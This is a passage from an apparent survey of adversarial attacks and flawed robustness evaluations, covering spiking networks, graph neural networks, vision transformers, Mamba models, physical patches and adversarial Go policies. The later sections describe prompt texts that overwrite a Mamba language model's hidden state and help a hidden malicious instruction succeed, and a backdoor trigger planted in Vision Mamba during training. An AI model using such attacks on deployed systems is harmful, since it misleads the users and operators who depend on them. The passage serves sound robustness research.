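They tested CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 attack steps. The table compares the success rates of their complete method and of the training surrogate with Auto-PGD, a standard version of PGD that adjusts its step size.

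| Network | Training surrogate, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, stable adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| The same, with limits on the weights | 70.8% | 86.4% |
| The same, with a penalty on gradients | 60.8% | 77.0% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 66.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial training, parallel spiking neurons | 78.5% | 98.6% |

The first network classifies 78.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. The stronger attack roughly halves its robust accuracy, from about 19% to 9% if the success rates cover only those pictures, or from about 25% to 12% if they cover the whole test set.

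A single sharpness for all neurons is enough to achieve most of that gain. With stable adaptive PGD in every case, the success rate on the first network was 75.1% with the training surrogate, 84.0% with the best single sharpness, and 88.4% with a sharpness adapted to each neuron. The best single value therefore provided about two-thirds of the improvement.

The last row of the table shows that a specialised attack can make a network seem more robust than it is. Parallel spiking neurons have no reset and learn a separate threshold for each time step. HART combines rate and timing information but derives its gradients from a particular neuron model. With Auto-PGD, it succeeded on this network only 44.7% of the time, which made it look the most robust of the five networks, but the adaptive surrogate showed it to be the weakest.

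HART slightly outperformed the adaptive method on a network that converts pixels into random spikes, succeeding 63.6% of the time compared with 62.8% when both attacks averaged over the randomness. Success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, so even the new figures probably overstate robustness. Earlier papers often compared attacks after only ten steps, which favours methods that make fast early progress. With 100 steps, rate gradients and the bell curve both did worse than the training surrogate on the first network.

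These networks are much less robust than the adversarially trained image classifier from 2018, which keeps 44% accuracy at the same budget. Wang and colleagues blame a weak training attack, which also undermined adversarial training in thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all. The attack typically takes only 5 to 10 PGD steps with the training surrogate. The architectures also differ, so the weak attack may not fully explain the gap.

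### Networks with random feedback

Some spiking networks are trained without ordinary backpropagation, partly because backpropagation is biologically implausible and hard to run on low-power chips. One alternative, feedback alignment, sends the error signal backwards through fixed random matrices instead of the network's own weights. The forward weights gradually adapt until the random feedback becomes useful for learning.

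Spiking networks trained with local learning rules had looked more robust than others largely because an attacker who computes gradients with the same rules gets a poor attack direction. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, Lin and Sengupta (2025) found that the attack grew weaker as they replaced the real weights in the backward pass with random matrices, one layer at a time.

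Their "hybrid" attack, the strongest they tested, copies the trained weights into a network of the same design, computes the gradient there by ordinary backpropagation with a surrogate, and attacks the original network with the resulting pictures. Both networks have the same weights and compute the same output, so this is better understood as a normal white-box attack with the right backward pass than as a transfer attack, which is what they call it. The random matrices are not used to classify pictures, so the attacker has no reason to use them.

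Lin and Sengupta also conclude that ordinary networks are more vulnerable than spiking ones to the hybrid attack, but their comparison used a single gradient step. Their PGD test of spiking networks used just three steps, each of 0.07, which is more than the entire budget of 16/255 in their hardest CIFAR-10 test. Because attacks on spiking networks converge slowly, these tests cannot show that spikes provide real robustness.

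### Moving spikes in time

Spiking networks are well suited to event cameras, in which each pixel sends an event only when it gets lighter or darker. Software sorts these events into a few time bins. In a binary recording, each entry shows only whether an event occurred, so an attacker can only flip it, not change it by a small amount such as 8/255. Lun and colleagues' attack on such recordings uses gradients to choose which entries to flip, checks the effect of each flip directly, and then removes unnecessary flips. It succeeded 82% of the time on CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, with fewer than 800 flips among 327,680 entries.

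Flipping entries creates or deletes events, which a check on event counts might detect. The attack in *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) only moves existing events to other time bins. Every event stays at its pixel, and no two events from the same pixel and of the same type may share a bin. The perturbation budget can limit how far each event moves, the total distance moved, or the number of events moved.

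The attack gives each event a probability for every permitted move. The forward pass sorts the moves by probability and carries them out in that order, skipping any that would break a rule or exceed the budget. The backward pass spreads each event over its possible destinations in proportion to the probabilities, which gives a smooth function to differentiate. When Yu and colleagues used the smooth version in the forward pass as well, the attack's success rate in one test fell from 98.5% to 84.3%. Athalye and colleagues had the same problem earlier when they used a substitute in both passes.

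On recordings of hand gestures divided into ten bins, moving each event by at most one bin fooled three binary-input networks 92% to 99% of the time. Moving 4,000 events, about 2.5% of the total, succeeded at least 98.5% of the time. Networks that received event counts for each bin were harder to fool. For one architecture, the one-bin attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on binary input and 65.9% on counts.

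These results are consistent with the shuffling experiment by Bu and colleagues, in which random reordering hardly affected accuracy. Random noise hardly affects an image classifier either, but an attacker chooses the few changes in timing that matter. Yu and colleagues argue that such shifts are realistic because sensors have timing errors. That seems doubtful for most of the shifts, since one bin in ten is a large part of a gesture that lasts seconds, although an event close to the edge of a bin needs only a tiny delay to cross it.

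Adversarial training against timing attacks worked badly. Without an attack, an undefended binary-input network had 95% accuracy on the gestures, while three versions trained on different timing attacks had between 23% and 48%. Each version's accuracy was below 10% against the attack it had trained on. To save time, the training attack had optimised the smooth version and applied the strict rules only at the end, so it may have been too weak for the network to learn much from it.

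### Changing the links of a graph

Defences that mask gradients usually do so through a component that a designer added. In a spiking network, the architecture itself masks gradients, so even an undefended model can look robust. Graph neural networks pose a different problem, because the model is usually smooth but its input graph is discrete.

A graph consists of nodes and the links, or edges, between them. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A graph neural network classifies each node by combining its features, such as the words in the paper, with those of its neighbours. A matrix A records the edges, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. One layer of the standard graph convolutional network, or GCN, computes

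H′ = max( 0, ÂHW + b )

where H holds the current features of all nodes, W and b are learned weights, and Â is A with each node also linked to itself and the values rescaled. The attacker adds or removes edges, and the perturbation budget Δ is the number of such changes.

Cora ML, a standard citation network, has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. A budget of 5% of the edges allows the attacker 253 changes, chosen from about 3.1 million pairs of nodes. The formula has a derivative for every entry of A, including pairs that have no edge yet. But the derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to an entry, and the attacker can only add or remove a whole edge.

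Graph attacks avoid this by relaxing the problem. They assign each pair of nodes a probability of changing the edge between them, and adjust these probabilities by gradient steps. After each step, a projection keeps the expected number of changes within the budget. Suppose the budget is 2 and four candidate edges have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. These add up to 2.6, so the projection subtracts 0.15 from each, leaving 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.05.

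At the end, the attacker samples many real graphs from the probabilities, for example 100, discards any that exceed the budget, and keeps the most damaging one. Some of the damage may be lost at this stage, because the search used fractional edges, which no real graph contains.

### Before or after training

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, so the model's weights stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so the weights themselves depend on the attacker's choice:

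maximise over Ã:  L( f_θ*(Ã), y ),  where θ* = the weights after training on Ã

The simplest poisoning attack reuses a graph made for evasion, which may also mislead a newly trained model. A stronger attack treats training as one long calculation and differentiates through every update. This needs far more computing power and memory, but it shows how each edge affects what the model learns.

Evasion and poisoning attacks need separate tests. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found that ordinary relaxed PGD was usually best for evasion against the whole test set, while attacks that differentiated through training were best for poisoning. They also distinguished global attacks, which use one altered graph to cause as many errors as possible, from local attacks on a single node.

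### Seven graph defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack; the usual test used graphs made to fool a plain GCN. Before running any experiments, they grouped the defences by method and chose seven, mostly the best-known in each group. They left out adversarial training, partly because adaptive poisoning attacks on it would take a great deal of computation.

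| Defence | Main idea | How the attack adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Used only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the strongest patterns in the matrix of edges | Used a smooth estimate of which changes survive |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph during training | Left out one training term and attacked several trained copies |
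| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Restored the gradient for edges below the cut-off |
| RGCN | Represents features as distributions and trusts uncertain ones less | Attacked directly, with a fix for numerical instability in poisoning |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered features | Fixed the random choices and started from an attack on ProGNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Let gradients reach nodes that were not yet neighbours |

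Several of these adaptations are forms of BPDA. The attack on Jaccard-GCN didn't need BPDA, because edges that the filter would remove have a zero gradient, so the attack ignores them. The filter's designers had noticed that earlier attacks tended to link dissimilar nodes, but many harmful edges link nodes that share some features. Breaking this defence took about half an hour.

SVD-GCN took three days and failed most completely. It treats the matrix of edges as a sum of patterns, keeps the strongest (50 in the study), and discards the rest. An earlier attack had mostly disturbed the weak patterns, so discarding them seemed a good way to remove it. The exact gradient through this step is very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues left the original graph's strong patterns fixed and estimated how much of each change would survive:

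R(A + D) ≈ R(A) + D ∘ S

R is the defence's filter, D is the attacker's changes, and S is a score for each pair of nodes. The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The score is high when both nodes contribute strongly to the patterns that the defence keeps. Edges between nodes with many links tend to score highest, so the attack concentrated on them.

On Cora ML, changing 2% of the edges (about 100) reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. In one test it fell to 9%, lower than the 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes. SVD-GCN's designers had tried their own adaptive attack, which allowed changes that no real graph could contain, but it did much less damage.

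Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the defences by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget for the strongest attack. For global attacks they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, since a defence that falls below that level is worse than discarding the graph. Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average. Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported.

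If anything, the comparison favoured the defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the settings of both the defences and the GCN for robustness where they could. But many researchers had already developed attacks for the GCN, so its measured robustness is probably more accurate. Better attacks on the newer defences could still lower their measured robustness.

The local results need more care because budgets went up to twice the target node's number of edges. An attacker with the largest budget could replace every real neighbour with a false one, and it is hard to say whether the node should then keep its original label. The comparison with the undefended GCN is still fair because it faced the same budgets.

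The main experiments used two small citation networks, and GRAND did noticeably better on one than on the other. In a single run on a graph of about 170,000 papers, a filter similar to Jaccard-GCN's helped against a standard attack, but against an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than no defence.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust, but passing is only weak evidence that it is, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack designed for a particular model did more damage to it than graphs made for the others. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test without the graphs made to break it.

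## Attacks on vision transformers and state-space models

Researchers developed most image attacks on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small sliding filters to a picture and combine the results over many layers. Vision transformers and state-space models use different mechanisms, but both are differentiable, so PGD works on them without the substitutes that spiking and graph networks need. The open question has been whether their designs resist attacks better than CNNs do or give attackers something extra to exploit.

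### Patches and attention

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the picture into squares. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one class token, which it later uses to choose the label. Each layer then mixes the tokens by attention. It computes a query q, a key k and a value v from every token, and the weight that token i gives to token j is

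aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

where d is the length of the query. Token i's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the weights are 0.7 for one patch and 0.3 for another, the output is 70% of the first value plus 30% of the second. A single layer can therefore combine opposite corners of the picture, which takes a CNN many layers.

### Whether transformers are more robust

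In early tests, vision transformers (ViTs) were more robust than CNNs. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, reported a robust accuracy of up to 59.8% for ViTs under AutoAttack, compared with at most 16.7% for CNNs. They attributed the difference to CNNs' greater reliance on fine, high-frequency patterns, which small perturbations easily disturb. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also found ViTs more robust in tests on 1,000 ImageNet images.

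Shao and colleagues compared public models that had between 2 million and 304 million weights. The plain ViTs were pretrained on 14 million images, while most of the CNNs were trained only on the standard ImageNet set. Shao and colleagues deliberately didn't match the training, because they thought a common recipe might suit one architecture better than another. As a result, the comparison can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of size, data and training.

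*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei et al., 2021) compared DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, with ResNet-50, a CNN with 25 million. Both trained on the same data for 100 epochs and reached about 77% accuracy. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, the transformer's accuracy fell to 22.1% and the CNN's to 17.8%. That budget is about a quarter of one brightness step, a smaller change than an ordinary image file can store. At the standard budget of 4/255, both models fell to 0%.

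They then trained both models adversarially at 4/255:

| Model | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual activation function (ReLU) | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50, the transformer's activation function (GELU) | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | 66.50% | 35.50% |

The transformer's nine-point lead disappeared when the CNN used the transformer's smooth activation function instead of one with a sharp corner. The training recipes still differed in other ways. Adversarial training of the CNN collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with its strong data augmentation, while the transformer did worse with the CNN's recipe. Matching the recipes exactly may therefore be impossible without handicapping one of the models.

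The choice of attack can also reverse which architecture appears more robust. According to *MIMIR* (2023), an earlier study found CNNs more robust than transformers of the same size under a single gradient step, but less robust under PGD. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) reported that one CNN kept 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack but fell to 0% under PGD. Two of their other attacks reduced every transformer and every CNN they tested to 0%.

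*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained models on six small datasets, with two losses and three fine-tuning methods. It tuned each model separately and tested them on clean images, on common corruptions such as blur, and under AutoAttack in three norms. A convolutional model had the best overall ranking on all six datasets. This does not prove that convolution is safer, because the models had at most 90 million weights and their pretraining varied, but it is hard to reconcile with a general advantage for attention. Some newer comparisons still train the architectures differently. The robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) share a threat model, but the ResNet had a shorter training schedule than the ViT and a different optimiser.

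### Attacks that use attention

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker change one patch of the image without limit, whereas an ordinary PGD attack makes small changes across the whole image. It targets a patch because attention operates on patches. The attack adds up the attention each patch receives from the others in the fifth layer and picks the patch with the highest total. It then optimises that patch's pixels to raise both the usual loss and the attention the patch receives.

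The two goals can conflict. When Fu and colleagues added them, the transformer DeiT-B kept 63.46% accuracy, compared with 22.12% under the usual loss alone. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient, much as orthogonal PGD does against detectors, lowered accuracy to 18.95%. The attention term therefore contributed only about three points, and most of the drop in accuracy came from concentrating the change in one patch.

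Their results for two models of similar size show how the ranking depends on the threat model (robust accuracy in %):

| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, each value by up to 8/255 | 66.83 | 51.16 |
| One patch, each value by up to 128/255 | 14.50 | 24.64 |
| One patch, no limit | 6.25 | 24.00 |
| 0.5% of the pixels, anywhere | 3.57 | 0.16 |

The transformer does better when the changes are weak or scattered, and worse when they are strong and fill a patch. These were the models' official versions, so their training again differed, but the difference probably favoured the transformer. Bai and colleagues had found that DeiT-S resisted a different patch attack much better than ResNet-50, with 47.7% accuracy against 19.7%. Adding two kinds of data augmentation to ResNet-50's training, one of which pastes parts of one picture into another, raised its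 accuracy to 52.4%. DeiT uses such augmentation by default and was still less robust than ResNet-50 under Patch-Fool. For the larger pair, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, the gap was less than four points.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explained why standard attacks make little use of attention. Write the output of one attention unit as A · X · W, where X holds the tokens, A the attention weights and W the learned weights that produce the values. By the product rule, a small change to the tokens changes the output in two ways:

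change in output = (change in A) · X · W + A · (change in X) · W

In the transformers measured, the first term was typically about one-twentieth the size of the second. PGD therefore treats the attention weights almost as constants and mainly changes the values that those weights multiply.

The softmax causes this, as it did in defensive distillation. Suppose a patch receives a weight of 0.0001 from some token. Raising the patch's score by 1 increases the weight to less than 0.0003, so the gradient is tiny, even though raising the score by 12 would increase the weight to 94% and make the token take nearly all its information from that patch.

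The remedy resembles the one for distillation: the attack works on the scores before the softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues maximise the average score between every query and the attacked patch's key,

L = (1/n) · Σⱼ qⱼ · k* / √d

where k* is that key and n the number of queries. They combine this over all layers and attention units with a smooth maximum, so that the attack can concentrate on the most vulnerable ones. A variant uses only the class token's query. They placed one patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and ran PGD for 250 steps. The last column uses the class-token variant (accuracy in %):

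| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD with momentum | With momentum and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, larger pictures | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, larger pictures | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

Momentum, which averages each gradient with earlier ones, can strengthen attacks on any model, and it accounted for much of the drop in accuracy here. Adding the attention loss reduced accuracy much further for ViT but only a little for DeiT. In the same test, Patch-Fool's loss, which uses the attention weights after the softmax, left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy, so it was weaker than the ordinary loss with momentum. The comparison with ResNet-50 is not quite fair, because no loss was designed specifically for the CNN and, as Lovisotto and colleagues note, a patch in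 the centre might reduce its accuracy more.

The clearest evidence of a weakness in attention comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds a CNN's output into a transformer. One version scored 54.4 on the standard 100-point measure of detection quality. A patch near one corner, covering less than 0.64% of the picture, reduced this to 31.8 when optimised with the usual loss and to 2.1 when the attention loss was added. The attack did as well when it ignored the detector's output and only redirected attention in the first transformer layer. The scoring left out objects that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was suppressing detections elsewhere.

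Defences designed for transformers, like other defences, are often not tested against attacks adapted to them. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, found that an attack's effect is small in the first layers and grows in later ones. Their defence identifies the neurons that matter only for adversarial pictures and scales their outputs down, for example to a tenth. They report 77.8% accuracy on adversarial examples without adversarial training. They tested the defence with a single gradient step, PGD and an attack that copies another picture's internal representation. Scaling is differentiable, so an attacker who knows which neurons the defence suppresses can run PGD through it, which would be a more reliable test.

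### Poor transfer and the mixed ensemble

Mahmood and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples made for one model fool another. They compared ViTs, ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are CNNs pretrained on a very large dataset. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.031:

| Made for | Tested on | Fooled |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | 88.9% |
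| ResNet-56 | ResNet-164 | 87.2% |
| ViT-L-16 | BiT-101x3 | 44.7% |
| BiT-101x3 | ViT-L-16 | 13.7% |
| ResNet-56 | BiT-101x3 | 11.8% |

An adversarial example transfers when both models respond to the same pattern. If CNNs depend more on fine detail, as Shao and colleagues argue, an attack on a CNN will mostly alter detail that a transformer uses less. That would fit the low transfer rate from BiT to ViT and the higher rate in the other direction. But it can't be the whole explanation, because examples transfer just as badly from ResNet to BiT, and both are convolutional. Differences in size and pretraining probably matter too. The choice of attack also affects transfer. Lovisotto and colleagues cite work that made examples from transformers transfer much better by leaving out the gradients through attention.

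Because adversarial examples transfer poorly between ViT and BiT models, one proposed defence holds one of each and picks between them at random for each picture. On ImageNet, examples made by attacking only the ViT fool the ViT every time and the BiT model 26.3% of the time. The average success rate is (100 + 26.3)/2, or about 63%, which seems to leave the system with 37% robust accuracy even though each model has none on its own.

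That calculation assumes that the attacker aims at only one model. Mahmood and colleagues' self-attention gradient attack, SAGA, replaces the single gradient in PGD with a blend of both models' gradients:

G = α₁ · ∇L(BiT) + α₂ · φ ∘ ∇L(ViT)

The numbers α₁ and α₂ balance the models, since otherwise the one with larger gradients would dominate. The map φ is the product of the ViT's attention weights through all its layers, multiplied by the image, and it emphasises the pixels that influence the transformer most. SAGA fooled the ensemble 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

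The defence failed because an image within the perturbation budget can fool both models even when examples made by attacking one rarely fool the other. SAGA searches for such images directly. An unweighted sum of the two models' gradients, which is EOT for a random choice between them, did worse than SAGA. That version lacked the attention map as well as the balancing weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether attention was needed.

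Mahmood and colleagues still recommend the ensemble against black-box attackers. Under a decision-based attack with 10,000 queries per picture, its robust accuracy was 66.5 points higher than a single model's on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come from the random choice of model, which an attacker could average out. Another attack trained a single transformer as a substitute, using the ensemble's answers, and left the ensemble with 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The obvious next attack would be to train one substitute for each kind of model in the ensemble and blend their gradients.

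### A running hidden state

Attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the input's length. A state-space model such as Mamba reads the tokens in order and keeps a fixed-size summary of what came before, the hidden state h:

hₜ = Āₜ · hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ · xₜ
yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

Here xₜ is the current token and yₜ is the output. The factor Āₜ = exp(Δₜ · A) sets how much of the old state the model keeps, and the model computes Δₜ, which is always positive, from the current token. For a state component with A = −1, a token with Δₜ = 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value, a token with Δₜ = 3 keeps 5%, and six consecutive tokens with Δₜ = 1 keep 0.25%. A state-space layer cannot recover what its state has lost, whereas a transformer can attend to any earlier token in its context.

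State-space models for images process the patches in sequence. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reported that the largest VMamba model beat a comparable Swin transformer by 12.2 points under PGD. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) found an advantage only for the smaller models under a single gradient step, while PGD reduced nearly every model's accuracy to about zero. This looks like the early results for transformers, whose lead under weak attacks disappeared under a stronger one.

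### Overwriting the hidden state

Because the input controls how much the model forgets, an attacker can insert text that makes it forget what it has just read. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested this with 120 summaries of research papers. Each prompt contained one summary, a short attack text, six unrelated summaries, and true-or-false questions about the first summary. A score of 0 is what guessing would get, and 1 means every answer is right.

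The comparison used Mamba-2.8b and the transformer Pythia-2.8b because they have the same size, context length and training data. Across seven attack texts, Mamba's score fell from 0.242 to an average of 0.091. Five of the seven texts lowered its accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two had no statistically significant effect. Reminding the model to focus on the first summary helped but did not restore its score.

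Pythia's score did not fall, but it was only 0.033 without an attack, which is close to guessing, so it had little room to fall. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer that scored 1.000 and stayed above 0.98 under every text. But SmolLM3-3B is instruction-tuned and Mamba is not, so the two are not matched as Pythia and Mamba were. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size that would allow a matched comparison with a capable transformer.

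Measurements inside the model give better evidence for an architectural cause. A simple search found six tokens after which the first layer's state was almost the same whether or not a summary had come before (a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction). A text with harmless content but a similar form reduced Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for one that told it to forget, so Mamba wasn't just obeying an instruction. But overwriting the first layer's state isn't sufficient, since most texts optimised to do this did less damage than the handwritten ones. The size of the activations in the 29th layer predicted the damage much better, with a correlation of −0.97.

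Jamba, a model with 52 billion weights, has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. Its score stayed at 0.99 or above with all seven texts, which suggests that a few attention layers are enough to recover the lost information. One optimised text reduced its score to zero, but that text contained a reserved end-of-text marker, and Le Mercier and colleagues doubt that the hidden state alone explains the result.

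They also placed similar texts before a malicious instruction hidden in the input. The instruction's success rate rose from 49% to 74% on Jamba and from 40% to 51% on a Llama transformer with 8 billion parameters, but fell from 27% to 17% on one with 70 billion. They consider this evidence of a state-space weakness, but it is weaker evidence than the memory test because the three models differ in size and training, and each may follow or resist the instructions in the attack texts for other reasons.

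The same group built a detector, *CLASP* (2026), which looks for unusual activations in Mamba's layers. Its score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.3% for whole documents and 91.6% for attack texts unlike those in its training data. An attacker who optimises against the detector might have to do less damage to keep the activations normal. Measuring that trade-off would show how much protection the detector gives.

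### Backdoors in Vision Mamba

A backdoor attack has a different threat model, in which the attacker interferes with training so that the finished model behaves normally until an image contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *BadViM*, assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, including the loss. Such an attacker has far more power than one who can only change inputs, and robust accuracy does not measure resistance to backdoors.

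They argue that Vision Mamba tends to forget a trigger confined to one patch as it reads the later patches. They therefore spread a faint trigger pattern over the whole picture, using the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. An extra loss term pulls the final hidden state of triggered pictures towards the average state of the target class. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.79% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 88.01%, compared with 87.95% for a model without the backdoor. Dropping patches, shuffling them or compressing the picture left the success rate above 98% on ImageNet.

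Wu and Zhang's own comparisons count against their claim that the hidden state is a central point of failure. Their backdoor attack succeeded 99.98% of the time on ResNet-18, a CNN, and 98.03% on MambaOut, a Mamba variant with the state-space component removed. An attacker who controls training can apparently plant this backdoor in any of these architectures.

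## Attacks in other settings: patches, board games, screenshots and training data

Most of the attacks covered so far make small changes across an input to get a wrong label. The four settings in this section differ in either what the attacker may alter or what the attacker wants. The same methods for attacking defences apply, and evaluators have made many of the same mistakes.

### Patches that must work from any angle

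In a patch attack, the attacker may change a small region of the picture without limit, for example by printing a pattern and wearing it. The camera may record the patch from many angles and distances and in different light, so the attacker uses EOT to average over such variations. To hide people from an object detector, the attacker looks for the patch p that solves

minimise over p:  E[ c(A(x, p, t)) ] + λ · V(p)

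Here A applies a random change t, such as a rotation or rescaling, to the patch and places it in photograph x. The detector's confidence that it has found a person is c. V measures how much neighbouring pixels of the patch differ, so a larger λ gives a smoother pattern. The average also covers many photographs, so one patch works on different people and backgrounds.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions, with 94 patches made for 11 detectors. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. The first two columns of figures are for fixed patches, which were made without regard to the defence.

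| Defence | What it looks for | Average score | Worst score | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – | – |
| SAC | Pixels that a trained network marks as a patch | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| PAD | Regions whose content differs from the rest | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NutNet | Regions unlike clean pictures | 76.5 | 55.8 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
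| DIFFender | The same, using a diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 | Less affected |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | Bypassed by smoother patches |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 | Adapting weakens the patch |
| Jedi | Regions with high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 | Adapting weakens the patch |

PAD relies on the Segment Anything Model, a large network that outlines objects in pictures. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the difficulty of optimising a patch through this network, and DIFFender's to its randomness. Both explanations are reasons why the search for a patch failed, which also happens under gradient masking. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, so a thousand attack steps would take more than eight hours even with one picture per step, not counting the time to compute gradients. An attacker could try a smaller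 segmentation network as a BPDA substitute. Until someone does, PAD's result is weak evidence of robustness.

The explanation for Zmask and Jedi is better because it concerns the patch rather than the search. A patch that avoids strong activity or high entropy also has less effect on the detector. But both defences did badly against some fixed patches, so an adaptive attack had less protection to remove.

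Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in five levels of light. The patches worked less well from further away. The defences' scores were 30 to 50% lower when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles. PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, which helps an attacker who wants to hide a person.

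Two certified defences scored about 70 against a standard patch attack, while the uncertified NutNet and PAD scored about 85. Zheng and colleagues count this in favour of the uncertified defences, but the attack was not adapted to any of the four, and certificates are meant to protect against adapted attacks. The certified defences' proofs assume a limit on the number and size of the patches.

Defences that learn from examples also depend on which patches they were trained on. SAC scored only 4.2 against one type of patch, but 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a larger collection that did not include that type. More varied training therefore helps against fixed attacks. Work on the board game Go has tested attackers that train again after the defence is retrained.

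### An opponent who trains against a fixed Go program

Two Go players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker is the Go program's opponent and can make only legal moves, so there is no perturbation budget. The outcome is also unambiguous, since the program either wins or loses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined.

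The attacker trains a new network in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker can query KataGo's network on any position but has no access to its weights or gradients. During search, the new network uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The new network learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule and attacked again. The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 72% with 10 million. Even 4,096 visits is far more search than KataGo needs to beat the best human players.

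The same attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats people. Wang and colleagues treat this circle as the sign of a real exploit, because an attacker that beat both KataGo and people might just be a stronger Go program.

Go should be a favourable case for defence. KataGo is far stronger than any person, the attacker has few options on each turn, and a human novice can quickly learn to avoid the cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

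| Defence | New attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more positions (May 2024) | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
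| The same | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer in place of a convolutional network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

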